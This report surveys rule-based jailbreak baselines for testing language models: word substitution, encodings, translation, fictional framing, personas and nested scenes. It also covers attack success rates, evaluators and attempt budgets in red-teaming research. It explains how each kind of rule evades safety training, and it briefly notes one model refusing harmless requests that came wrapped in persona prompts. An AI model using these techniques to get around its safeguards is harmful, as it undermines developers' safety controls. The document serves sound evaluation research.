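# Simple rule-based baselines in jailbreak testing of language models

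## What simple jailbreak baselines are and what they are for

A simple jailbreak baseline is a test of a language model's safety training that takes little computation. The tester takes a request that the model should refuse, rewrites it by a fixed rule, sends the result and checks whether the model now answers. Researchers run these baselines alongside automated attacks that need far more computation, and developers can run them again whenever a model changes.

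A language model first learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text, much of it from the internet, and acquires some abilities that its developer does not want the public to use. The developer then trains it further for safety. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from example answers written by people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developer adjusts the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes both techniques as ways to curb harmful outputs. One habit the model learns from this training is refusal, or declining certain requests.

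A model learns to refuse harmful requests from examples, and its safety training may have covered disguised requests less thoroughly than plain ones. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a method for testing models against jailbreaks, gives this as one reason why disguising a request can work.

A forbidden request is a test request that the model should refuse. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. As a harmless example, suppose an operator tells a chatbot never to reveal how a certain novel ends. "How does the novel end?" is then the forbidden request, and any input that gets the chatbot to reveal the ending is the equivalent of a jailbreak. This restriction comes from an instruction rather than training, but NIST counts both as technical restrictions that an attacker may try to get around.

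*JailbreakZoo* (Jin, Hu and colleagues, 2024) traces the word "jailbreak" to hackers who exploit flaws in a software system to gain privileges they were never meant to have. NIST classifies a jailbreak as a kind of direct prompting attack, in which the attacker is the model's own user and needs only the ability to send it messages. In indirect prompt injection, by contrast, a third party plants instructions in a web page or document that the model will later read.

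### A rule fixed in advance

A rule-based baseline uses a function T that turns any request q into a prompt T(q). For each forbidden request q, the tester sends T(q) to the model under test, M, and receives the response M(T(q)). The tester chooses T before the test begins, applies it to every request, and does not change it in response to the model's replies. The control condition is the direct request, where T(q) = q, so the tester sends q unchanged and receives M(q).

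For the chatbot with the novel, T might replace "novel" and "end" with other words whose meaning the chatbot has to recover (word substitution), or leave the question intact and present it as part of an imagined scene (hypothetical or simulation framing). In both cases, the scorer must compare the response with q, not T(q). A scene in which two readers chat about a book satisfies the rewritten prompt, but it doesn't answer the original request unless someone in it gives away the ending.

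A search-based attack improves its prompt as it goes along, by gradients, by sampling or with the help of another model's feedback. Three such attacks turn up constantly in the literature:

- GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) uses the model's own gradients to improve a string of tokens added to the request, which, by the estimate of Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, takes 20 minutes on an A100 processor for a single test case against a model of 7 billion parameters.
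- AutoDAN evolves handwritten prompts with a genetic algorithm, and in the set-up of Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, it spent 100 optimisation steps with a batch size of 256.
- PAIR spends the labour of a second language model, which revises the prompt over several rounds, and Nguyen and colleagues also gave it a third model as judge and up to nine responses from the model under test.

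(Two different attacks carry the name AutoDAN, one genetic and one based on gradients, so anyone reading a results table should check which of them the row refers to.)

A fixed rule requires only one text operation and, at its simplest, one response from the model. Testers can use it without access to the model's weights.

A tester can apply a simple rule without running a search, but finding the rule may have taken one. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, followed people who share jailbreak prompts online and found 28 accounts that had kept refining theirs for more than 100 days. A tester who copies one of those prompts is using the result of a search that someone ran by hand against some model. If that was the model now under test, the earlier search gives the "simple" baseline a considerable advantage. A tester who tries thirty rules and reports only the one that worked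 has also run a search, on a smaller scale. Testers should therefore report where a rule came from and how many others were discarded before it was chosen.

Names also vary between papers. Jin and colleagues reserve "rule-based" for methods that split up or disguise a request. They call prompts that stay the same for every request "demonstration-based". In this report, both count as rule-based baselines as long as nobody revises the prompt based on the model's replies.

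### Attack success rate

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of forbidden requests for which a human or automatic evaluator judges at least one response a success. If an attack succeeds on 12 of 50 requests, the ASR is 24%.

Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 forbidden requests, unchanged, to Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight model. Their strictest-worded evaluator, the language model Qwen3-30B working from a written scoring guide, counted the responses to 24% of them as successful. On the same model and requests, a fixed fictional frame scored 32%. That is a difference of only four requests out of 50, which the study does not claim is statistically significant, so reporting the 32% alone would make the frame look far more effective than it was. Against Llama 2-7B, which answered none of the direct requests, the frame scored 30%. The frame therefore accounts for all of its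 score on Llama 2 but perhaps a quarter of its nearly equal score on Vicuna.

ASR counts successful requests, not successful responses, and the two rates can differ widely. If a tester draws five responses to each of 50 requests, and 12 requests produce one success each, the ASR is 24%, although only 12 of the 250 responses (4.8%) were successes. Mazeika and colleagues instead define ASR as the share of test cases that succeed, with one response to each. The two definitions give the same result when an attack supplies one prompt per request. When it supplies many, their definition gives the average success rate across prompts, while the per-request definition counts a request as a success if any of its prompts succeeds, so the per-request ASR is always at least as high.

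### Three uses, and the limits of each

One use of a baseline is to put a lower bound on how vulnerable a model is. If a fixed rule gets answers to 12 requests out of 50, a person with no special skill or computing budget can get at least those 12, and so can a better-equipped attacker, who can use the same rule. The bound depends on the evaluator, because each failed attempt that it counts as a success raises the figure, possibly above the model's true vulnerability.

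A low score is much less informative. A rule that fails on every request gives a lower bound of zero, which holds for any model. Nguyen and colleagues found that placing a fixed set of demonstrations before the request got Llama 2-7B to comply with none of the 50 requests, according to the Qwen3 evaluator, while the fictional frame worked on 15. A tester who had tried only the demonstrations might have called the model robust. It is better to run several different rules, count a request as broken if any of them works, and report the total number of responses, because each extra rule is also an extra try.

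Even a wide set of fixed rules does not represent an attacker who adapts to the defence. *AlcaTRAz* (2026), which presents a defence that rewrites incoming prompts, distinguishes three kinds of attacker: one who does not know that a defence exists, one who knows that some defence is active, and one who knows its exact rule and can optimise against it. Its experiments replay fixed attacks, so the paper limits its results to the first kind. A developer's report that old jailbreaks no longer work should likewise be read as evidence only about attackers who do not know of the defence.

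Baselines also show what a more elaborate attack adds. If direct requests succeed in 4 of 50 cases, a fixed rule in 12 and a gradient search in 20, the search gains 16 percentage points over the rule. It would appear to gain 32 points if compared only with direct requests, but a few lines of text could produce half of that gain. For an attack like AutoDAN, which starts from handwritten prompts, those prompts are the most informative baseline because any improvement over them comes from the genetic search.

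An attack's margin over a simple baseline depends on which rule was used as the baseline, since another fixed rule might have closed the gap. The margin can also come from extra attempts rather than better prompts. Nguyen and colleagues asked Llama 2-7B each of their 50 requests 100 times, in the original wording and at an ordinary sampling temperature. The Qwen3 evaluator had found no successes with one response per request, but with 100 it found at least one success for half of the requests (about 42% in an informal reading by hand). So an attack that drew 100 responses per request and reached 50% on this model would have shown no advantage over repeating the original request, though a paper that compared it with a single direct request would report a gain of 50 points. Nguyen and colleagues recommend running the unmodified request both with a single attempt and with the same settings and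 number of responses as the attack.

The remaining use is regression testing, which in software engineering means rerunning old tests after a change. The tester keeps the prompts, sampling settings and evaluator the same and changes only the model. A shift in ASR beyond the usual variation between runs then suggests a change in the model or in a filter the developer has placed around it. A search-based attack is less suited to this use because it would find new prompts for the new version, so the two results would come from different inputs.

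A regression test can show whether a known vulnerability has been fixed or has returned, but not whether a fix is general or covers only the familiar wording. After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, Shen and colleagues found that about 71% of the jailbreak prompts in their collection had an attack success rate below 0.1. But when they changed some of the words in the most effective prompts, the rate rose from 0.477 to 0.517 with 1% of the words changed, 0.778 with 5% and 0.857 with 10%.

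Direct requests also belong in the regression set. Mazeika and colleagues found that between the June and November 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the success rate of user-made templates fell from 24.5% to 2.8%, while that of direct requests rose from 21.3% to 33.0%. A tester who reran only the templates would have reported a large improvement and missed that the model had become more likely to answer direct forbidden requests.

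### From forum posts to comparison conditions

Ordinary users wrote the first widely used jailbreaks. They began sharing them soon after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, on Reddit, Discord servers and websites that collect prompts. Shen and colleagues gathered 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 and identified 1,405 as jailbreaks. These came from 803 accounts, most of which shared only one. The jailbreaks averaged 555 tokens, about one and a half times the length of an ordinary shared prompt. From September 2023, sharing moved to the prompt-collecting websites, which supplied at least three quarters of new jailbreaks in the following months.

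Automated attacks appeared in 2023, and for a while researchers rarely compared them with jailbreak prompts written by users. Mazeika and colleagues surveyed ten papers and found at least nine different ways of evaluating an attack, and few attacks appeared in more than one comparison. The paper that introduced GCG compared it with three other methods that optimise tokens, while Shen and colleagues tested only user-made prompts. Nobody could tell from these results whether hours of gradient search worked better than a prompt copied from a forum.

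HarmBench's comparison of 18 attack methods on 33 models includes two simple baselines, Direct Request and Human Jailbreaks, the second of which inserts each request into a fixed set of user-made templates. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026), a study of methods for detecting jailbreaks, credits HarmBench and a similar benchmark, JailbreakBench, with making it possible to compare methods reproducibly.

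Fixed prompts are still used. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) tests template-based attacks with budgets of 5 to 36 queries per run, alongside attacks driven by a language model with a budget of 80. This difference matters when comparing their raw success rates. *AI Security Leaderboard* draws its working set of techniques largely from what people share publicly. Other laboratories can easily reproduce public rules, but developers can just as easily collect them and train against them, so a low score on a well-known prompt may reflect training on that prompt more than general resistance.

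## The main kinds of rule and what each one tests

A model that refuses a direct request may have learned to avoid a topic, a set of words, or blunt questions in English, and its refusal looks the same in each case. Fixed rules help to tell these cases apart because each kind of rule changes only one part of the request.

Six common kinds of rule appear below, applied to the chatbot that must not reveal how a novel ends. The words that signal a request for the ending are "novel" and "end". A request is identifiable if a human reader can see what the user wants without undoing a substitution or a code. This definition covers only the text, so showing that the model recognises the request takes separate evidence.

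| Kind of rule | What happens to "How does the novel end?" | Telling words visible? | Request identifiable? | Decoding needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word substitution | "How does the voyage land?" | No | Only with synonyms | Yes, except with synonyms |
| Simple encoding | "Ubj qbrf gur abiry raq?" | No | No | Yes |
| Translation | "Comment finit le roman ?" | Not in English | Yes, to a reader of French | No, but the model must know the language |
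| Hypothetical or fictional framing | A member of an imagined book club asks it | Yes | Yes | No |
| Assigned persona | The user puts it to an invented critic, whom the chatbot plays | Yes | Yes | No |
| Simulation and nested scenes | A character in a play within a play asks it | Yes | Yes | No, but the model must follow the layers |

### Rules that change the wording

Word substitution replaces the words that reveal what a request is about but keeps the sentence structure. The mildest version uses synonyms. "How does the book finish?" has the same meaning as the original question, and the model needs only ordinary English to understand it. With arbitrary stand-ins, such as "voyage" for "novel", the model has to recover the meaning from the context or from a key that the tester supplies. Both versions test whether the model learned to refuse requests because of their meaning or only because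 of the words usually used to express it. Arbitrary stand-ins also test whether the model can decode the request, so a reply about sailing shows that the model misunderstood and gives no evidence about its safety training.

A simple encoding transforms the characters of a request by a published scheme. ROT13 moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, leetspeak swaps letters for digits that resemble them, and Base64 turns the text into a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. A person looking at the result can tell little beyond which scheme was used, although most people can read leetspeak. These encodings test whether a model's refusals extend to every form of text it can read.

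The result therefore depends on how well the model reads. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, sent benchmark questions to five of Anthropic's Claude models through 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which used ciphers. When they audited transcripts from three of the models, they found that Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that the less capable Haiku 4.5 could not. A model may thus score zero on an encoding rule because it cannot follow the question, and a more capable successor may start to answer even if its safety training is no worse. A tester can check for this by sending a harmless question in the same code. (Decoding can also make the answer worse, which is a problem for scoring.)

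Translation leaves a prompt readable to anyone who knows the language. It tests whether refusals that a model learned in one language carry over to another, and what the result means depends largely on the language chosen. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a benchmark of systems that detect harmful prompts, uses low-resource languages, which offer little text for a model to learn from. It leaves out widely used languages because safety training in them is extensive. Developers have probably prepared for harmful prompts in French but may not have prepared for them in Zulu.

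The same scarcity of text affects the translator. Waibl and colleagues had a language model translate 720 requests, and 74 of the translations still failed their quality check after five attempts. If a model doesn't comply because it can't understand a garbled translation, a tester who looks only at the success rate would wrongly credit its safety training.

### Rules that change the setting

Hypothetical or fictional framing keeps the question's exact wording but presents it as part of a story or a supposition. For example, the prompt might say that a member of an imagined book club asks how the novel ends, or that the whole exchange is hypothetical. The chatbot has nothing to decode, but it must work out whether an answer inside the frame would reveal the same information as an answer outside it. For the ending of a novel, it plainly would. The rule tests whether training made refusal depend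 on the content of the answer or on how sincere the question seems.

In an assigned-persona rule, the user gives the chatbot a character to play, such as a critic who discusses endings freely, and then asks the question in plain words. The chatbot then has two descriptions of how to behave, one from the operator and one from the user, and its answer depends on which one it follows. The rule tests the assumption that a model keeps its limits in any role it plays.

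In a simulation, the model writes the events of an imagined situation, or the output of an imagined machine, as if they were happening. Nested scenes place one imagined situation inside another. For example, a play might show an author writing a radio drama in which a listener asks a librarian how a novel ends. The question is still stated in full, but the model has to keep track of who is speaking at each level and recognize that the librarian's answer also reaches the real user. Simulations test whether the model still refuses a request made within a fiction, and nesting adds more layers of fiction between the user and the request.

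Testers usually apply these frames as templates with a gap for the request. Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* that inserting a request automatically can produce an incoherent sentence, which the model may misunderstand. For example, a template written for questions won't fit a statement. Waibl and colleagues left hate speech out of their jailbreak data because most of those prompts were statements, not clear requests. Reading the completed prompts before sending them can catch broken sentences, which can lower the success rate just as refusals do.

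Rules can also be combined. If T₁ translates a request and T₂ sets it in a scene, then T₂(T₁(q)) is a fixed rule too. The number of combinations grows quickly. Waibl and colleagues use BET, a tool for composing attacks from 148 building blocks, such as past-tense rewording, and ran these in 843 configurations. When a combined rule succeeds, the tester has to run its parts separately to find out which mattered.

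### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two ways in which safety training can fail, and later researchers still sort jailbreaks by them.

Competing objectives arise because developers train one model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make these goals conflict. For example, a user can accompany a harmful request with a harmless-looking instruction about the form of the answer, chosen so that any refusal would break it. The model must then either break the user's instruction or disobey the operator by answering. If it begins to comply, it is also unlikely to reverse abruptly, because few of the ordinary texts it was trained on do so.

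Wei and colleagues trace this conflict to the training objective. The RLHF used to train InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, also penalises the model for moving away from its starting point and for getting worse at predicting ordinary text. Training has to balance safety against these other terms, and a larger model trained the same way would have the same trade-off.

Mismatched generalisation arises because a model learns to read far more kinds of text than its safety training covers. A chatbot may be able to decode "Ubj qbrf gur abiry raq?" even if its safety training included no examples of refusing encoded requests. It then answers the question as it would any other. Wei and colleagues expect the problem to worsen with scale unless developers broaden safety training to match, because more capable models can read more codes.

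Peláez-González and colleagues restate competing objectives and mismatched generalisation in terms of training data. Competing objectives concern responses that are labelled both helpful and harmful in the model's later training. Mismatched generalisation concerns text from the model's first training that the later training never covered, either as helpful or as harmful.

To test their account, Wei and colleagues compared 30 conditions, including the direct request, on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, all announced in March and April 2023. They used 32 forbidden requests from the developers' own red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful output), taking 16 from OpenAI's GPT-4 report and adapting 16 from Anthropic's data. They sampled at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness. They labelled each response by hand as a refusal, an on-topic answer, or unclear, where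 "unclear" meant that the model had misunderstood the prompt or strayed from the subject.

| Condition in Wei and colleagues | GPT-4: answered | GPT-4: unclear | Claude v1.3: answered | Claude v1.3: unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 3% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Leetspeak | 9% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| ROT13 | 16% | 62% | 3% | 91% |
| Base64, request only | 9% | 3% | 0% | 3% |
| Base64, with a condition on the answer's form | 34% | 0% | 38% | 6% |
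| Most successful persona prompt | 75% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Most successful combination | 94% | 3% | 81% | 12% |

Developers have since replaced these models, so the percentages are of historical interest, but the unclear responses still show why a low answer rate is not by itself evidence of robustness. With ROT13, Claude v1.3 answered only 3% of requests, but it refused only 6%, and the remaining 91% of responses were unclear.

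Two further comparisons test the competing objectives account. GPT-4 complied with 22% of the requests when the prompt told it to begin its answer with an agreeable opening, and with 6% when the opening was a neutral greeting. It complied with 25% when the prompt ruled out the usual phrases of refusal, and with none when the researchers inverted those rules. The wording of the instructions therefore mattered, as the account predicts, but the difference between 22% and 6% is five requests out of 32. Claude v1.3 complied with none of the requests under either opening, so the comparison of openings provides no evidence about that model.

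Wei and colleagues then ran their three best attacks on 317 new requests, written by GPT-4, that they had not looked at while designing the attacks. The most successful combination scored 93% on GPT-4 and 87% on Claude v1.3, so it was not just fitted to the first 32 requests. But they had kept only requests that both models refused when asked directly. Direct requests would therefore score zero on this set, and the scores don't measure how much the attacks improve on direct requests in general.

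### How well the two failure modes sort the rules

The results do distinguish encodings from personas. The best persona prompt succeeded 97% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75% on the more capable GPT-4, while Base64's success rate rose from 3% to 34%. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, 91% of the responses to Base64 were unclear. This fits the idea that encodings exploit a skill that the weaker model lacked and that personas don't require. But the models differed in more than capability. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 also responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5.

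Even Base64 is not a pure case of mismatched generalisation. Encoding only the request scored 9% on GPT-4 and 0% on Claude v1.3, and scores were much higher when the prompt also set a condition on the form of the answer. Wei and colleagues relate this to how dictating the opening of the answer works, their main example of competing objectives.

It is harder to say what personas test. Wei and colleagues classify them under competing objectives because persona prompts consist largely of detailed instructions for playing the part. They tested four popular persona prompts from a sharing site. On GPT-4 the scores ranged from 0% to 75%, so persona prompts can differ widely in their effect. On Claude v1.3 three scored 0% and the other 9%, and there was evidence that Anthropic had trained the model to refuse harmful role play.

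If examples of the right behaviour were enough to close this gap, the gap looks like a lack of coverage, which would make it mismatched generalisation. But the original classification could still be right if the examples only shifted the balance between following instructions and refusing. Both explanations predict the low scores, so we can't use the scores to choose between them.

Claude's scores were zero, but it also refused a harmless control request under the same persona prompts. It had apparently learned to refuse the prompt's form regardless of its content. Waibl and colleagues found a similar problem in dedicated jailbreak detectors. On harmless requests wrapped in jailbreak-like prompts, these detectors had a median false-alarm rate of 50.4%, compared with 14.2% for general-purpose language models used as detectors.

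Nested scenes raise the same difficulty. Peláez-González and colleagues class nested stories under competing objectives, but by their own definition a play within a play could equally fall outside the safety data, since few training examples are likely to have resembled it. Following the layers is also a comprehension task, more like decoding than weighing one instruction against another.

The two papers disagree about how to classify synonyms. Wei and colleagues list them under mismatched generalisation. Peláez-González and colleagues treat them as a small disturbance of the input and add another weakness, lack of robustness, for parts of R where the training examples are too sparse. Which classification is right depends on whether a reworded request falls outside the safety data or into a sparse part of it, and nobody can settle that without seeing the data. Wei and colleagues say they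 could confirm their account only indirectly, because the models were proprietary.

Peláez-González and colleagues also need a class of mixed attacks, in which they place ten published works, including *Jailbroken*. The two failure modes seem to work better for describing the elements of an attack than for sorting attacks into separate categories. They are most useful for checking what a set of rules covers. A tester who uses only ciphers has hardly tested conflicting instructions, and one who uses only personas has not tested unfamiliar codes. A rule's success doesn't show which weakness it exploited.

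### Where a fixed rule ends

A fixed rule always turns the same request into the same prompt, so another laboratory can rebuild the prompt from a full description of the rule. The 28 jailbreaks of Zhu and colleagues meet this standard because each prompt is built from a template, plus an encoding scheme for the ciphers, without a language model. Like prompts copied from a forum, these jailbreaks were often the result of an earlier search. Many came from experienced red-teamers, and some contain strings that an optimisation method had found.

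Waibl and colleagues use many of the same labels for prompts made differently. Scripts produce most of their encodings, but for personas, hypotheticals and nested scenes, a language model writes a new scenario for each request. Generating these scenarios was expensive, so the five techniques in this group split one share of the data, while the other eight got one share each.

A scenario that a language model writes anew for each request is not a rule-based baseline, even if it requires no search and is described as simple. The model can fit the scenario to the request, so the success rate partly measures how well the model writes. It may also soften the request or change its meaning, and a second run may produce different wording. Comparing such an attack with a search-based one can still be informative, but it doesn't show how well a few fixed lines of text would have worked.

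In word substitution, a tester may replace words from a list drawn up in advance or have a language model pick out the revealing words in each request. Only the list is a fixed rule, though both methods can produce prompts that look identical. Wei and colleagues made this distinction in 2023, when they used GPT-4 to choose which phrases to disguise in one attack. They called that attack "model-assisted" and reported it separately.

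Category names are an unreliable guide to whether a method is a simple rule. *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) sorts 17 methods into six classes, and its "heuristic-based" class consists of methods that search by mutation, random changes or genetic algorithms. Jin and colleagues class MasterKey as "rule-based", although it relies on a model trained to write jailbreaks. Chu and colleagues class the same method as "fine-tuning-based", and Peláez-González and colleagues put it under lack of robustness. Judging a "simple" or "rule-based" baseline therefore requires checking the paper's methods for what produced each prompt and whether it would produce the same one again.

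Translation is a borderline case of a fixed rule, because testers often use a trained system to do it. It can reasonably count as fixed if the tester names the system and its version, and never chooses between translations based on how the model under test responds. Testers can also save the translations, or even model-written scenes, and reuse them for regression testing. But to test a request outside the saved set, they would need the system that wrote the prompts, which its developer may have since changed or withdrawn.

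## Setting up a fair comparison

A tester needs another figure to compare with a fixed rule's success rate, and it is easy to choose a misleading one. In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported that an attack called Generation Exploitation succeeded on 89% of requests to Llama 2-13B, against 31% for GCG. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) examines how these figures were produced. Generation Exploitation drew 392 responses to each request, eight under each of 49 sampling configurations, and a scoring model picked one to pass to the evaluator. GCG got a single response per request. If a model answers a request only 1% of the time, 392 tries have a 98% chance of producing at least one answer, so much of the 58-point gap may come from the number of tries.

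### When two success rates can be compared at all

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an ASR as an estimate of an underlying probability, just as a survival rate in a drug trial estimates patients' chances in general. To define that probability, a tester must specify what counts as success, which population the requests come from, and the conditions under which the attacker works, including how many tries count as one attempt at a request. Two ASRs can support a claim about which attack or model is better if they meet two conditions. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the two underlying probabilities are worth comparing for that claim. The second, measurement validity, is that each ASR measures its own probability without systematic distortion.

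The comparison of Generation Exploitation with GCG is not coherent, because the first figure estimates the chance of at least one success in 392 tries and the second estimates the chance of success in one. A larger sample would make both estimates more precise but would not make them comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under the old one. They suggest a closer match that uses the 500 versions of the prompt GCG produces on the way to the last one. A tester could take 392 of those and count a request as broken if any of them works.

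Drawing 392 responses may well take less compute than running 500 steps of gradient search, which is a reasonable defense of the original comparison. But this defense is about success for a given amount of compute, so a tester would have to measure the compute each attack uses to support it.

Validity can fail even when both sides of a comparison use the same requests, the same budget and the same evaluator. If α is the true success rate, an evaluator reports on average

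TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of real successes that it recognises and FPR the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. In one of the paper's worked examples, two models both have a true rate of 50%, and the evaluator judges 80% of responses correctly for each. But its mistakes on one model are mostly false alarms and on the other mostly misses, so it reports 60% for the first and 46% for the second. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore ask testers to report an evaluator's error rates separately for each model and each attack.

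These conditions matter when comparing two attack success rates. A tester who only wants to know whether a model can be jailbroken doesn't need them, because one jailbroken response, checked by a person, is enough to show that it can.

### The forbidden requests

An ASR depends on the requests used to measure it, and many published sets of requests are poor. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) reviewed the sets in common use in *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* before building their own. In AdvBench, which a language model wrote, 24 of the 520 requests ask for instructions for making a bomb, so an unusual weakness or strength on that one subject could change a model's ASR by almost five percentage points. Other sets contain requests that have no good answer. One in the set of Shen and colleagues asks whether the user has cancer "based on these symptoms" but lists none, and one in the MasterKey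 set asks for classified information that no public model should have seen.

Jailbreak test sets can include requests that models answer without a jailbreak. MaliciousInstruct, for example, has a question about cannabis products that are legal in many places, and GPT-4 readily answers it. Such a request counts as a success for every attack and for asking directly, so including it understates both the model's safety and the differences between attacks.

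Chouldechova and colleagues found the same fault in the 160 requests of Chu and colleagues. The direct request alone had scored from 31% on Llama 2-7B to 52% on Vicuna-7B, and between 80% and 94% in some categories. One of the "adult content" requests asks for tips on using dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for one of the ten requests about political activities, arguably for seven, and not at all for two. Llama 3 refused the one clear violation. Many of the requests ask only whether the model *can* do something, so a model can answer yes without doing it. Chu and colleagues concluded that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were especially vulnerable in this category, despite OpenAI's explicit ban, but the scores may mostly reflect harmless questions.

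If direct requests score high, testers should reread the requests. They should be equally careful when comparing categories, because nobody has calibrated the difficulty of, for example, a set of requests about fraud against a set about hate speech.

Souly and colleagues built the StrongREJECT set of requests partly by filtering seven earlier sources. They dropped whole categories that models almost always answered, such as lobbying, and removed near-duplicates by comparing embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as numbers. They then tried the remaining requests on nine models from different companies and discarded those that models readily answered. They sorted the rest into six categories and removed by hand any that were vague, unanswerable or dangerous to answer in public. Of the 1,311 requests in the earlier sources, 92 remained, including 25 of AdvBench's 520. They added 221 new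 requests, for a total of 313, with at least 50 in each category.

The questions also had to be ones that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour. Evaluators can check such answers against known facts, and researchers can publish responses without revealing much. However, the set contains no difficult questions. A high score therefore shows that a model will answer forbidden requests, but not that it would help much with a task that a search engine could not already support.

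A tester who keeps only the requests that the model under test has just refused can't record a success rate of zero for direct requests, because the model may answer the same request the next time. This effect can be large. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated requests to Llama 2, half eventually got an answer. Unless the tester runs the direct requests again after filtering, an attack that adds nothing will still appear to beat them. Screening results also go out of date as providers change their policies and models' behavior changes.

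Duplicate requests are hard to remove. Nguyen and colleagues used 50 AdvBench requests that earlier researchers had selected to avoid repetition, but three of the 50 are about making explosives and three are about breaking into a government database.

### The control conditions

The success rate for a framed request depends on how willing the model is to answer, how well it understood the prompt, how many tries it had, and how good its answer could have been. Each control holds all but one or two of these constant. The table reuses the example of the chatbot that must not reveal how a novel ends, with an imagined book club as the frame.

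| Control | What the tester sends | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request, once | "How does the novel end?" | How often the model answers with no rule at all |
| Direct request, repeated | The same question, as many times as the attack gets | What extra tries achieve without any rewriting |
| Frame with a harmless request | The book club asks who wrote the novel | Whether the model can follow the frame and will respond to it |
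| Frame on a model without refusal training | The book club asks about the ending, and the chatbot has no instruction to keep it secret | How good an answer the frame allows when nothing holds it back |

Papers most often leave out the control of sending the direct request repeatedly. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of the 160 requests from Chu and colleagues, unchanged, to a Llama 2 chat model 50 times. For 83% of the requests, at least one response passed the evaluator. The main text gives the model's size as 7B, but an appendix gives it as 13B. The best of the 17 attacks that Chu and colleagues had tested scored 88% on Llama 2-7B, and most of the others scored below 60%.

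That result needs discounting because the two studies used different evaluators, the sampling temperature of 2.0 was far above ordinary settings, and many of the 160 requests were harmless. It still puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that an attack with 50 tries succeeds because of its prompts. Nguyen and colleagues also recommend keeping the outcome for each request, so that readers can see which successes the attack added.

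Putting harmless requests into the same frame helps show whether the frame confuses the model or the model has learned to refuse it. If the chatbot cannot tell the book club who wrote the novel, it may have withheld the ending only because the frame confused it. If it understands the question but refuses to take part in any book club, it has learned to refuse the frame, as Claude v1.3 apparently had with persona prompts. Suppose an encoding rule gets answers to 10% of forbidden requests, but the model answers only 30% of harmless questions in the same code. The 10% is then much weaker evidence that safety training worked than it would be if the model could read every question.

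Souly and colleagues ran this control on a larger scale. They put 171 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, through 37 jailbreaks and sent them to GPT-4o. They also sent all 313 forbidden requests through the same jailbreaks to Dolphin, a version of the open model Mixtral 8x7B trained not to refuse. Since Dolphin answers with or without a jailbreak, they attributed any difference between jailbreaks to their effect on answer quality. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that most reduced refusals in other models tended to lower the quality of the answers.

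Part of this pattern may be an artefact of measurement. Souly and colleagues measured how well a jailbreak prevented refusals by searching for stock refusal phrases, which a garbled response does not contain. A jailbreak that merely confuses models would therefore appear to make them both more willing and less able. The trend also describes 37 methods together and does not predict the effect of any single rule, so a tester still has to run the control on the rule being tested.

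A model without refusal training is a good control only if it understands text about as well as the model under test. Dolphin, for example, may fail to follow a nested scene that GPT-4o would follow easily. The ideal control is the same model with its refusals removed. The model's developer can make this version, and so can anyone testing an open-weight model. For a model available only through an interface, harmless requests are usually the best substitute.

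### The attempt budget

Suppose that each response to a certain request has the same probability p of being a success, and that no response affects another. One response fails with probability 1 − p, and K responses all fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^K.

If each try succeeds with probability p = 5%, the chance that all K = 20 tries fail is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one success is 64%. Fourteen tries are enough to pass 50%. For p = 1%, Nguyen and colleagues give a chance of about 60% after 90 tries and 98% after 400, with the same prompt and model.

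Evaluator mistakes accumulate by the same formula. If an evaluator wrongly marks 1% of failed attempts as successes, and its mistakes are independent, then after 50 tries per request it will mark 39.5% of requests as broken even if the model never gave a harmful answer. An error rate that looks negligible for single responses may be far too high when each request gets many tries.

The formula holds for a single request, but applying it to the average rate for a set can greatly overestimate how many requests the model will answer. If the model answers each of 50 requests 5% of the time, 20 tries at each should get answers to about 32 of them. If it answers five requests half the time and the other 45 never, the average is still 5%, but 20 tries at each will get answers to only five. When rates differ between requests, the result is always lower than the formula predicts from the average, because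 extra tries add little for requests the model answers easily and nothing for those it never answers.

Chouldechova and colleagues drew 49 responses to each of 100 requests from Llama 2-13B at a range of sampling settings. The average success rate of a single response stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, yet the share of requests with at least one success rose steadily with temperature. Higher temperatures lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it slightly above zero for others, which was enough to produce a success in 49 tries.

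The assumption fails differently at temperature 0. The model gives the same response every time, apart from small variations caused by the hardware, so twenty tries provide little more information than one.

Adaptive attacks break the assumption on purpose. PAIR's second prompt depends on how the model responded to its first, so the chance of success changes from one round to the next. The general expression is

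1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_K),

where p_k is the chance that try k succeeds given that all the earlier ones failed. Nobody can work out the later terms from the first.

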